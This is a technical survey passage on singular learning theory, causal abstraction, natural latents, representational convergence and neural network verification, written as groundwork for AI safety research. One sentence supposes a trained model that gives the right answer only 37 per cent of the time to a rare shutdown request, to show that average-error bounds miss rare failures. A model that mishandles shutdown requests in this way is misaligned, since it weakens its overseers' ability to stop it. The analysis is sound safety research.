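Watanabe's theory of learning from data, which he set out in a 2009 book, is not limited to neural networks. It describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a weight to every setting of a model's parameters, as Solomonoff's predictor does to programs. The weights are called the prior distribution before any data arrive and the posterior distribution afterwards.

The central quantity is the free energy *F*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data when averaged over the prior. For *n* examples,

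*F* = *nL* + λ ln *n* + smaller terms,

where *L* is the average loss of the best setting on the data and λ is the learning coefficient. A model with a lower free energy explains the data better, so λ is a penalty for complexity. It also determines how well the learner generalises. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives λ/*n* as the expected generalisation error, meaning how much worse the learner predicts new examples than the true source would.

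In a regular model, different parameter settings make different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from the best setting. λ is then half the number of parameters. Neural networks are not regular, because one can often change many weights together without changing the output. In these singular models, the volume of settings with excess loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ as ε decreases, apart from logarithmic factors.

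Take the model *y* = *abx* plus random noise, with parameters *a* and *b* between −1 and 1, and suppose that the true function is zero. Apart from a constant, the excess loss is *a*²*b*². This is zero whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = 0, so the perfect settings form a cross. The share of settings with an excess loss below ε is

√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The power of ε is 1/2, so λ = 1/2. A regular model with two parameters, such as *y* = *ax*₁ + *bx*₂, has an excess loss of *a*² + *b*². The settings with an excess loss below ε form a disc that covers πε/4 of all settings, so λ = 1. For ε = 0.0001, 5.6 per cent of settings fall below ε in the singular model, compared with 0.008 per cent in the regular one. With 1,000 examples, the expected error is 0.0005 for the singular model and 0.001 for the regular one. The singular model has the same λ as the one-parameter model *y* = *cx* because only the product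 *ab* affects its output. λ also measures redundancy in larger networks, where it is harder to see.

The theorem requires the examples to be independent draws from one source. It also requires the loss to be an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that around every point it equals a power series. This causes difficulties with ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The standard version also requires that some setting of the parameters reproduce the true source exactly. That is doubtful for language models, since presumably no setting gives exactly the distribution of human text.

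### Turing machines as points in a smooth space

The rule table of a Turing machine is a list of discrete symbols, with nothing halfway between "move left" and "move right". *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) makes the table continuous by replacing each instruction with a probability distribution over possible instructions. For example, an entry might be "move left" with probability 0.9 and "move right" with probability 0.1. Each time the universal machine looks up an instruction, it draws one at random from the distribution. Ordinary tables are the corners of the space of these tables, where every probability is 0 or 1. After a fixed number of steps, the probability of each output is a polynomial in the entries of the table. Watanabe's theory therefore applies to the problem of learning a program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

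Clift and colleagues proved an upper limit on λ. Suppose the tables have room for *M* states and *N* symbols, and a machine with only *M*′ states and *N*′ symbols can solve the problem. Then λ is at most ½(*M* + *N*)*M*′*N*′. With room for 10 states and 5 symbols, the space has 750 dimensions, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 375. If a machine with only 2 states and 3 symbols can solve the problem, λ is at most 45.

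The posterior weight near a correct program shrinks roughly as *n*^−λ, so programs with a small λ get a growing share of the weight. Solomonoff's predictor also gives simple programs more weight, but it does so through its prior. Here the same preference appears even with a uniform prior, because more of the noisy tables around a simple program work nearly as well. A wrong program can also have more weight than the correct one for a while. Suppose its loss is 0.01 higher per example, but its λ is lower by 5. If we ignore the smaller terms, the wrong program has more weight until 0.01*n* exceeds 5 ln *n*, at about 4,200 examples.

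In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) ask what we can learn about how a program works from the shape of the loss around it. Their main example is a machine that reads a string of As and Bs and accepts it if it contains an A. The machine starts in the state "reject", moves right when it reads a B, and switches to "accept" and stays put when it reads an A. With two states and three symbols, there are 30 possible errors in reading its table of instructions. They ran the machine for two steps on all six strings of one or two letters, introducing one such error at a time. For 24 of the 30 kinds of error, a single error never changed the answer. For instance, it doesn't matter what the machine writes on the tape after finding an A. But an error in the instruction to remain in the state "accept" makes it reject strings it should accept.

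The loss does not curve in the 24 directions that correspond to harmless errors. Two of the other six directions are also flat, because some errors have proportional effects on every string, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. The loss therefore curves in only four of the 30 directions. Murfet and Troiani also prove that if errors can occur only in *d* of the directions and the machine still gives the right answer after any *C* errors, then λ for this restricted problem is at most *d*/(2(*C* + 1)). For the 24 harmless kinds of error, *C* is 1, so the bound is 6 instead of 12.

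λ is therefore an internal property, since two programs can give the same output for every input and still differ in λ because reading errors affect them differently. An error in the valve program's formula, for example, would affect every temperature at which the cap does not apply, while an error in one entry of a stored table would affect only one temperature. A Bayesian learner that sees only inputs and outputs may therefore prefer one algorithm over another that computes the same function. Murfet and Troiani hope that the internal structure of neural networks can also be worked out from the shape of the loss, but so far they have only small examples to support this hypothesis. When they compared two different machines for the same task on a single entry of the table, the loss had the same shape for both.

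The theory is also limited to Turing machines that run for a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs and share one finite set of states and symbols. Enlarging that set can accommodate any finite collection of machines, but no single set covers them all. Because of these limits, undecidability does not arise. The geometry also depends on the choice of universal machine. If that machine had a built-in shortcut that recognised part of a program and looked up the result, the geometry would no longer reflect the structure of that part. A theorem limits the effect of this choice on Kolmogorov complexity, but Murfet and Troiani know of no similar theorem for the geometry.

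### Estimating λ for trained networks

Nobody can calculate λ by hand for a large trained network. Researchers instead estimate a local version for the setting *w** at which training stopped. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) does this for transformers with the formula

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss near *w** − loss at *w**).

The average comes from a random walk that starts at *w**, tends towards lower loss, and is pulled back towards its starting point. The number β controls how strongly the loss guides the walk. If the loss barely rises as the weights move, λ̂ is small.

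For the program that looks for an A, Clift and colleagues used a related method to estimate λ and got values between 3.2 and 8.1, with standard deviations from 1.0 to 3.5. They describe these estimates as rough. They had proved that the true value is at most 8, whereas a regular model with 30 parameters would have λ = 15.

Testing the method on a larger scale requires networks whose true λ is known. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses deep linear networks with 100,000 to 100 million parameters. These networks have many layers but no nonlinear functions, such as ReLU, between them. The results depended on the step size of the random walk, though two versions that adapt their steps were less sensitive to it. These two versions could rank networks by λ at smaller step sizes than they needed to estimate λ accurately. Comparisons of λ between networks, or between stages of training, may therefore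 be more reliable than the individual estimates.

A deep linear network can compute only linear functions, so good results on such networks may not carry over to transformers, for which nobody knows the true values. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the method was numerically stable only after tuning. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact local values for another class of models and suggests running the estimator on them, which would be a useful test.

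### Gradient descent is not Bayesian

A more basic objection is that developers do not train networks by Bayesian learning, which would take far too much computation. They use stochastic gradient descent, which follows a single path through the space of weights and estimates each step from a small random batch of data. *Math for AI safety* acknowledges that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but describes the two methods as closer than they appear.

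Under some assumptions, random batches make gradient descent behave like a random walk that visits parameter settings with roughly the probabilities that a version of the posterior assigns them. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the steps must be small, the batches must be much smaller than the dataset, and the noise must vary only slowly from one setting to the next. If every step uses all the data, the noise vanishes and gradient descent no longer samples. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that the long-run distribution of gradient descent is close to a posterior corrected for how hard each region is to reach, and they report experiments that support this.

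*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with equal noise in all directions and a very small learning rate. Take the loss *a*²*b*² from the earlier example, and suppose training has reached *b* = 0 with *a* = 1, where the loss is zero. Noise keeps pushing *b* slightly away from zero, which raises the loss more when *a* is larger, so on average the gradient pushes *a* towards zero as well. This push grows as 1/*a*, and training ends up trapped at the centre of the cross, the most singular point. Larsson's general result suggests that training moves to more and more singular solutions until it reaches the most singular one it can reach along a continuous path of perfect solutions. It would not reach a better solution that has no such path to it.

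A result of this kind would answer the objection, but this one is incomplete. Larsson identifies the likely limit of the process but does not prove convergence to it. The noise of real gradient descent is not equal in all directions, and non-analytic activations would need a separate theory. Larsson also analyses the loss on a fixed dataset, while Watanabe's λ comes from the loss on the true source.

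### Averages and rare failures

Both theories give exact limits and rates, which most theorems about wide classes of systems do not, but the rates are too slow to confirm the probabilities of rare events. Suppose a random network's output for some input has a variance of 1 in the infinite-width limit. The limiting probability that the output exceeds 5 is then about three in ten million. Confirming that a real network's probability is this small would require the error from finite width to be even smaller. Even if the unknown constant in the bound of Agazzi and colleagues were 1, the network would need a width of more than ten trillion.

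The error λ/*n* is an average over inputs from one source, so it has the same weaknesses as the Occam bounds. If λ were 1,000 and the learner had seen a billion examples, the expected error would be a millionth of a nat. A model would have the same error if it gave the only right answer a probability of 37 per cent on one input in a million, such as a request to shut down, and was perfect on the rest.

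These theorems also do not identify the algorithm that a trained network has learned. The Gaussian limit describes the network before training, and λ is a single number that can be the same for very different algorithms.

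## Internal structure shared across architectures: theorems and experiments

Wentworth expected alignment to need methods for examining a system's internals that still work on new designs. Such methods are possible only if systems of different designs share some internal structure, for instance because they implement the same algorithm. Whether two systems implement the same algorithm depends on what "implements" means, and under a loose definition every system implements every algorithm. Philosophers argued about this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, and it has come back in research on neural networks.

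### Putnam's rock

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton. For example, an automaton without inputs might alternate between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can therefore label the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and the others "B". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, just like the automaton.

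Putnam had matched the rock to only a single run of the automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that an automaton's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state without a label, so nothing ensures that B follows A. Many automata also have states that a given run never reaches, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

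But Chalmers found that the argument is easy to repair. The system only needs a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever somebody sets it. The system's states can then be labeled so that each dial setting corresponds to a run of the automaton from a different starting state. Such a system meets the stricter definition for every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concluded that these automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

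To implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, a system must at least produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Its inner workings hardly matter otherwise if it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. The record determines which state any given automaton would be in, so one can label each possible record with that state. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that works out whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine implements the second.

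To avoid this, he proposed automata whose state has many components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. This would distinguish the two valve programs from the radiator example, because only the original has a part that holds the intermediate value 12*t*.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the claim, weaker than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system goes through the same run as the automaton. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, asks whether Chalmers's account or any other prevents one system from implementing several automata at once. Both papers are mainly about minds. For learned systems, the most useful observation comes from an online post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*. The list 1, 2,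 3 and so on implements any Turing machine by Putnam's method, because step *N* can correspond to the number *N*, but such a mapping only lists the steps of a computation that somebody else has to carry out.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way of testing which algorithm a network implements. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm stores in a variable *B*₁ whether the first pair matches, stores in *B*₂ whether the second does, and then compares the two. The test goes like this:

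1. Run the algorithm on two squares and two circles. Both pairs match, so the output is "yes".
2. Run it on an input whose first pair is a square and a triangle. *B*₁ is now "different".
3. Repeat the first run, but replace *B*₁ with its value from the second run. The output changes to "no".
4. Do the same with the network, replacing the activations that supposedly hold *B*₁, and check whether its output also changes to "no".

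Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

A single neuron rarely holds a single variable. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, the alignment map, that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They replace some of these numbers and then reverse the map. In a network trained on the puzzle, no set of neurons corresponded to *B*₁, but the algorithm fitted the network once the activations were rotated. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent.

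A rotation is a very simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if the map can be any reversible function. In that case every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, as all finite texts and all digital pictures are.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
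- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm, and its layers can match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the map to do the computation that the network was supposed to do. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute what *B*₁ should be and store it separately. After *B*₁ is replaced, the stored numbers identify both the original input and the new value of *B*₁. The inverse of the map then only has to turn these into activations that produce the algorithm's output, and the third assumption ensures that such activations exist.

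Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments. It is especially close to Chalmers's result about systems that record their inputs, since a layer whose activations identify the input is such a record. With unrestricted maps, whether a network implements algorithm *A* depends only on its outputs, apart from the technical conditions, and no longer on its internal structure.

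Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps. They used a network with three layers of 16 units, on a version of the puzzle whose objects were lists of numbers. With rotations, the algorithm that computes both *B*₁ and *B*₂ fitted much worse in the third layer than in the first two. With a non-linear map, which was a reversible network of ten layers, it fitted almost perfectly in all three, and accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even for networks with random weights. But an algorithm that copies the first object before computing the answer stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small to fit this algorithm, so a map that provably exists can still be hard to learn.

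In the experiments on language models, the task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. Of the Pythia models tested, those with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task in training, and those with 31 and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, even though the theorem does not cover untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers fitted it almost perfectly from the start. A rotation came close to a perfect fit only late in training, roughly as the model's own performance improved.

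### Which maps to allow

One answer is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, usually because later layers can easily read linearly stored information. However, Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store information non-linearly. The direction of an activation vector encodes the symbol, and its magnitude encodes the position. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but nothing guarantees that a new architecture will store its variables linearly.

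Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary language model with an extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. No other part of the model reads this neuron. Suppose it is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that another number, −1 for singular and 1 for plural, determines whether the model continues with "is" or "are". A rotation by 45 degrees replaces the two numbers with their sum and their difference, apart from a constant factor. For "The man next to the counter", the sum is −4 and the difference is −2. For "The woman next to the counter", the sum is 2. If a researcher replaces the man's sum with the woman's and reverses the rotation, the extra neuron becomes 0 and the number for plural becomes 2, so the model continues with "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb,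 although gender has no effect on that choice.

Distributed alignment search also found such false features in trained language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a feature. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without this showing where the network represents each variable. Alternatives to exact matching have the same problem, because the maps between a circuit and its simplified description are not unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks through linear maps that cannot enlarge their inputs, which at least rules out maps that amplify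 a faint signal.

Geiger and colleagues prefer a different kind of restriction. They accept the broad definition of "implements", because even a contrived map gives researchers control over the network, but they argue that some true claims of this sort explain nothing. A good explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces because it uses the algorithm with *B*₁ and *B*₂, it should also be able to solve the puzzle with arrows pointing up and down. The non-linear maps for the Pythia models failed a test of this kind, because their accuracy was low on sentences with names that were not in the maps' training data.

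One can apply this criterion to any map and any system, whatever the architecture. But it is a matter of degree and relies on experiments, so it doesn't restore a theorem. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues does not establish whether a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

### Natural latents

Causal abstraction starts with a human's guess about the algorithm. Another approach is to work out which internal variables any good model of the world must contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the predictions with latent variables, quantities in the agent's model that nobody observes directly. Because many models give the same predictions, Bob's variables may have no obvious relation to Alice's.

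Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 10 per cent of the time, the other 90 per cent. Somebody picks a coin and tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Alice's latent variable is the kind of coin, and it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent variable, the two batches are independent. Once Alice knows the kind, the first batch tells her nothing more about the second.
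- **Redundancy:** each batch alone is enough to determine the latent variable. Either batch reveals the kind with near certainty.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Bob might instead track which of the factory's ten machines made the coin, where five machines make each kind. His variable also makes the batches independent. It contains more information than Alice's, but anyone who knows which machine made the coin can work out its kind.

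Their theorem states that this always happens. If Λ makes *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent, and each of *X*₁ and *X*₂ determines Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. The exact version has a short proof:

1. By redundancy, Λ′ is a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂, and the two functions always give the same value.
2. Given Λ, the observations *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so these two values are independent as well.
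3. Two quantities that are independent and always equal cannot vary. Given Λ, there is therefore only one possible value of Λ′.

So if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that makes the observations independent. The converse also holds. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially makes the two observations independent. For Alice's guarantee to cover these choices, each observation alone must determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

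### Errors and randomness

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem includes error terms, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits of entropy. (A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome known in advance has none.) If mediation fails by at most ε₁ and redundancy by at most ε₂, then someone who knows Λ has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty left about Λ′.

They work this out for a coin whose chance of heads, Λ, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Given Λ, two batches of 1,000 tosses are exactly independent. Λ′ is the majority result in the first batch, and the second batch nearly always has the same majority unless the coin is almost fair. After seeing the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is 0.058 bits on average, so by the theorem Λ determines Λ′ to within about 0.12 bits.

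Neither variable is a good natural latent here, though. The majority fails mediation badly, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and the majority accounts for less than one bit. The chance of heads fails redundancy, because 1,000 tosses determine it only to within a few percentage points. If we round it to three decimal places, about 5.6 bits of uncertainty remain after one batch.

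Redundancy in this strict sense requires a deterministic latent, one that each observation fully determines. A weaker condition, which also allows stochastic latents, requires only that either batch add hardly any information about the latent once the other is known. For the chance of heads, a second batch adds about half a bit. That is much less than 5.6 bits but not negligible, and larger batches don't reduce it, because a second batch of equal size always halves the variance of the estimate.

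The weaker condition also weakens the conclusion. Suppose Alice adds the result of a private coin toss to her natural latent. The new variable still makes the batches independent, and once she has seen one batch, the other gives her no more information about the variable. But Bob cannot work out her toss from anything in his model. His variable can determine the part of a stochastic latent that concerns the world, but not its noise. The theorem therefore needs determinism for its full conclusion, unlike the theorem about world models, where assuming determinism made little difference at low failure rates.

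The choice of observations also matters, because the proven error bound grows with their number. The bound is poor if each of 1,000 rolls of a die counts as a separate observation, but much better if the same rolls are divided into two groups of 500. The theorem therefore applies to Alice's and Bob's concepts only if they agree on how to divide the world into observations.

### Soares's objection to the earlier theorems

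These results are a second attempt. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who had pursued a similar idea, criticised Wentworth's earlier theorems in an online review. He used a box of gas to explain the hope behind them. The average energy of the particles is enough to predict the probabilities of one particle's velocity after a long time. A better prediction requires knowing the starting conditions in extreme detail and simulating the entire gas, so even a superintelligence would probably use something equivalent to energy. If concepts such as "tree" and "window" were like this, an AI system would have them too, and people might learn to recognise them inside it.

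Soares liked this hope but found the mathematics disappointing. One of the theorems, the telephone theorem, describes how information passes along a chain of variables, as in the children's game. In the limit of an infinitely long chain, the only information left is what every step conserves perfectly. Suppose each step flips a bit with 1 per cent probability. In the limit, no information about the original bit remains, but after ten steps more than half a bit is left, which the theorem does not show. Soares objected that there are only finitely many windows. He also found an example in which the information in the infinite case differed from the limit of the finite cases, so the theorem could not serve even as an approximation. He accused Wentworth of overselling such results, though he thought somebody might repair them.

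Wentworth replied that their discussions took place when he was most optimistic about how widely the mathematics applied, and that he had underestimated the difficulty of finite approximations. Another researcher had never felt misled, because Wentworth had always told him the mathematics was not yet robust.

The 2025 theorem answers the technical objection because it works for two observations and states the error in bits. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are coins, dice, gases and systems in which some quantities change much more slowly than others. The theorem does not show that "window" is a natural latent. Showing that it is would require specifying *X*₁ and *X*₂ for a window and measuring both errors.

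The theorem also doesn't show that a network has the variable in question. It applies to any agent whose latent variables make the observations independent, but to apply it to a network, researchers need an alignment map to find those variables among the activations. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that make the observations independent, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem.

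### Belief states inside a transformer

For some artificial data, theory predicts exactly what a network should represent. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports an experiment on such data. The residual stream is the list of numbers a transformer carries from layer to layer for each token. A belief state is the list of probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the process generating the data.

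The main experiment uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Suppose that at each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs the new state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. An observer starts with a belief of 1/3 for each state. After the token A, the belief is 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If B comes next, it becomes 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, and if A comes again, it becomes about 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences of tokens form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

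The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next token, without giving it any information about the hidden states or the triangle. They then looked for a linear map from its final residual stream to the triangle, and the resulting picture closely resembled the predicted fractal.

Part of this result follows from the task. Like the competent agents in Nayebi's theorem, a perfect predictor must distinguish histories that call for different predictions, but no theorem shows that a linear map must be able to recover the difference. In this process, however, the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so a network that stored only those probabilities would contain the same fractal. A stricter test needs a process in which different beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. The paper reports that transformers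 represented these differences too, in some cases spread over several layers.

In 2025 Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Adam Shai reported similar geometry in recurrent networks, as one would expect if the geometry comes from the data and not from attention. But Mess3 has only three hidden states, and nobody can write down the belief states for English text.

### Features in transformers and state-space models

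With real text, researchers have to compare the networks with one another. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with Mamba, a state-space model. Like a recurrent network, Mamba carries a state of fixed size from one token to the next instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention.

To compare the two models, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to write each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features, and many of them respond to something a person can name. Most of the features in the two models were similar.

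They also compared induction circuits, which continue repeated text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once and "Mrs" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier "Mrs" and predicts the token that followed it. Mamba's induction circuits were analogous in structure to those in transformers, except that Mamba writes the information about a token into its state one position later. A tool that looked for the information at the token's own position would miss it.

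The comparison depends on the method, because a sparse autoencoder describes every network as a sum of features, whether or not the network works that way. Similar dictionaries are still informative, since we would not expect two unrelated networks to have features that respond to the same text. The result supports Wentworth's view that a method can examine a network's internals and still apply to other architectures, and Rumbelow's guess that adapting it takes some work.

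### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. *Representing Beauty* (2025) reports that many researchers have since replicated the main observation with small caveats, and that one group has translated between the representations of different models without paired examples.

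The main measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. Suppose a vision model is given 1,000 pictures and a language model is given their captions. For each item, the overlap is the fraction of its ten nearest neighbours in one model's representations that are also among its ten nearest in the other's. The average would be about 0.01 by chance and 1 if the neighbours always matched. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models rises as language models get better, but the highest value was only about 0.16. They left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

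Other measures compare overall geometry. Centered kernel alignment, for example, compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that such scores can rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. One reason is that researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the scores were independent random noise, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of 2,304 about 3.5, so larger models would appear more similar even if they had nothing in common.

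The remedy is to shuffle the items in one of the models, which destroys any real correspondence, and measure how high the score still gets. After this correction, the upward trend in centered kernel alignment and other global measures largely disappeared, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. So as models get larger, they become more similar in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them. The critics call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

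Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can make the trend in the global measures vanish, because of how it treats the maximum over layers. They consider it open whether the overall geometry converges. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the neighbour measure, and that there is no consensus on what the models would be converging to.

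*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may be converging on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, but rejects the inference that they are converging on a single underlying reality. A shared statistical model would be enough for interpretability tools, which only need models to resemble one another. However, an overlap of 0.16 is little help to such tools, and agreement about neighbours does not show that two networks compute anything in the same way.

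### Shared data and shared training

The networks in these comparisons differ in architecture but have much else in common. Transformers and Mamba models both learn by gradient descent to predict the next token of human-written text. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, often of things people also write about. The models may develop similar internal structure because the world has a structure that every good predictor must learn, or because their training data reflects the same people's choices about what to record.

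The distinction hardly matters for a new architecture trained on the same data, since either cause would make the old tools useful. It matters a lot for a system that learns mainly from reward in simulated environments, or from data produced by other AI systems. To separate the causes, researchers could keep the architecture fixed and vary the data. The belief-state experiments come closest to this, because the researchers know exactly which process generated the data.

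Today's architectures are not a random sample of future ones, since developers choose new designs partly because they resemble designs that already work. The natural latents theorem avoids this problem because it holds for every pair of agents that meets its conditions. But it requires both agents to make the same predictions. A system that predicts some observations better than people do fails this condition for those observations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that people could translate the system's new concepts into their own.

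The most direct evidence about future designs comes from checking an earlier finding on a newer design. Researchers described induction circuits in transformers before Mamba existed, and Wang and colleagues later found the same mechanism in Mamba, shifted by one token. This is only one success, and developers train Mamba in almost the same way as a transformer.

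## Proofs and estimates for individual trained networks

The theorems and experiments so far concern many systems at once, so they can cover only what those systems have in common. A proof about a single trained network can use its actual weights. The limit on such proofs is their length, not Rice's theorem.

### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

Consider a network with one input *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first computes ReLU(*x*), the second computes ReLU(−*x*), and the output *y* is their sum. We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

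Interval arithmetic keeps track of only the lowest and highest value that each number can take:

1. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, so does −*x*.
2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. Because *y* is the absolute value of *x*, it never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic ignores that the two neurons depend on the same *x* and cannot both output 1.

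We can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. The first neuron outputs 0 when *x* is between −1 and 0, and the second outputs 0 when *x* is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases. Branch and bound repeats such splits until every case has a proof or one yields a counterexample. The number of cases can double with each neuron, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

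Here we can also avoid the split by bounding each neuron with a straight line. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. The *x* terms cancel when we add the two bounds, leaving 1. Linear bound propagation applies such bounds through the whole network. The best current verifiers combine it with branch and bound and run both on graphics chips.

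### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, a university project called α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

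| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | suitable turn advice in a given range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same class throughout a box around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same class after small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same class after small changes to any pixels | 160 of 200 |
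| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | same class after small changes to any pixels | 123 of 200 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of the properties to be verified for it involve only a single pixel. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound than ReLU, and the vision transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify. None of the main benchmarks includes a language model that generates text.

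One benchmark consists of logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, converted into ReLU networks much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles, so worst-case hardness did not prevent verification at this size.

Researchers have also applied automated theorem provers to networks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, uses the same framework as general-purpose logic solvers such as Z3. It makes assumptions about which neurons are active, and when they lead to a contradiction, it records the reason so that it does not try the same combination again. Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of an AI. Two people built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers found no incorrect results.

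A verdict of "proved" is only as reliable as the program that gives it. A tool called ACT reported all 200 properties of the vision transformers as proved, far more than any other tool did. These results may be correct, but the benchmark was unlikely to expose a mistake because its designers had excluded nearly all images with known counterexamples. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

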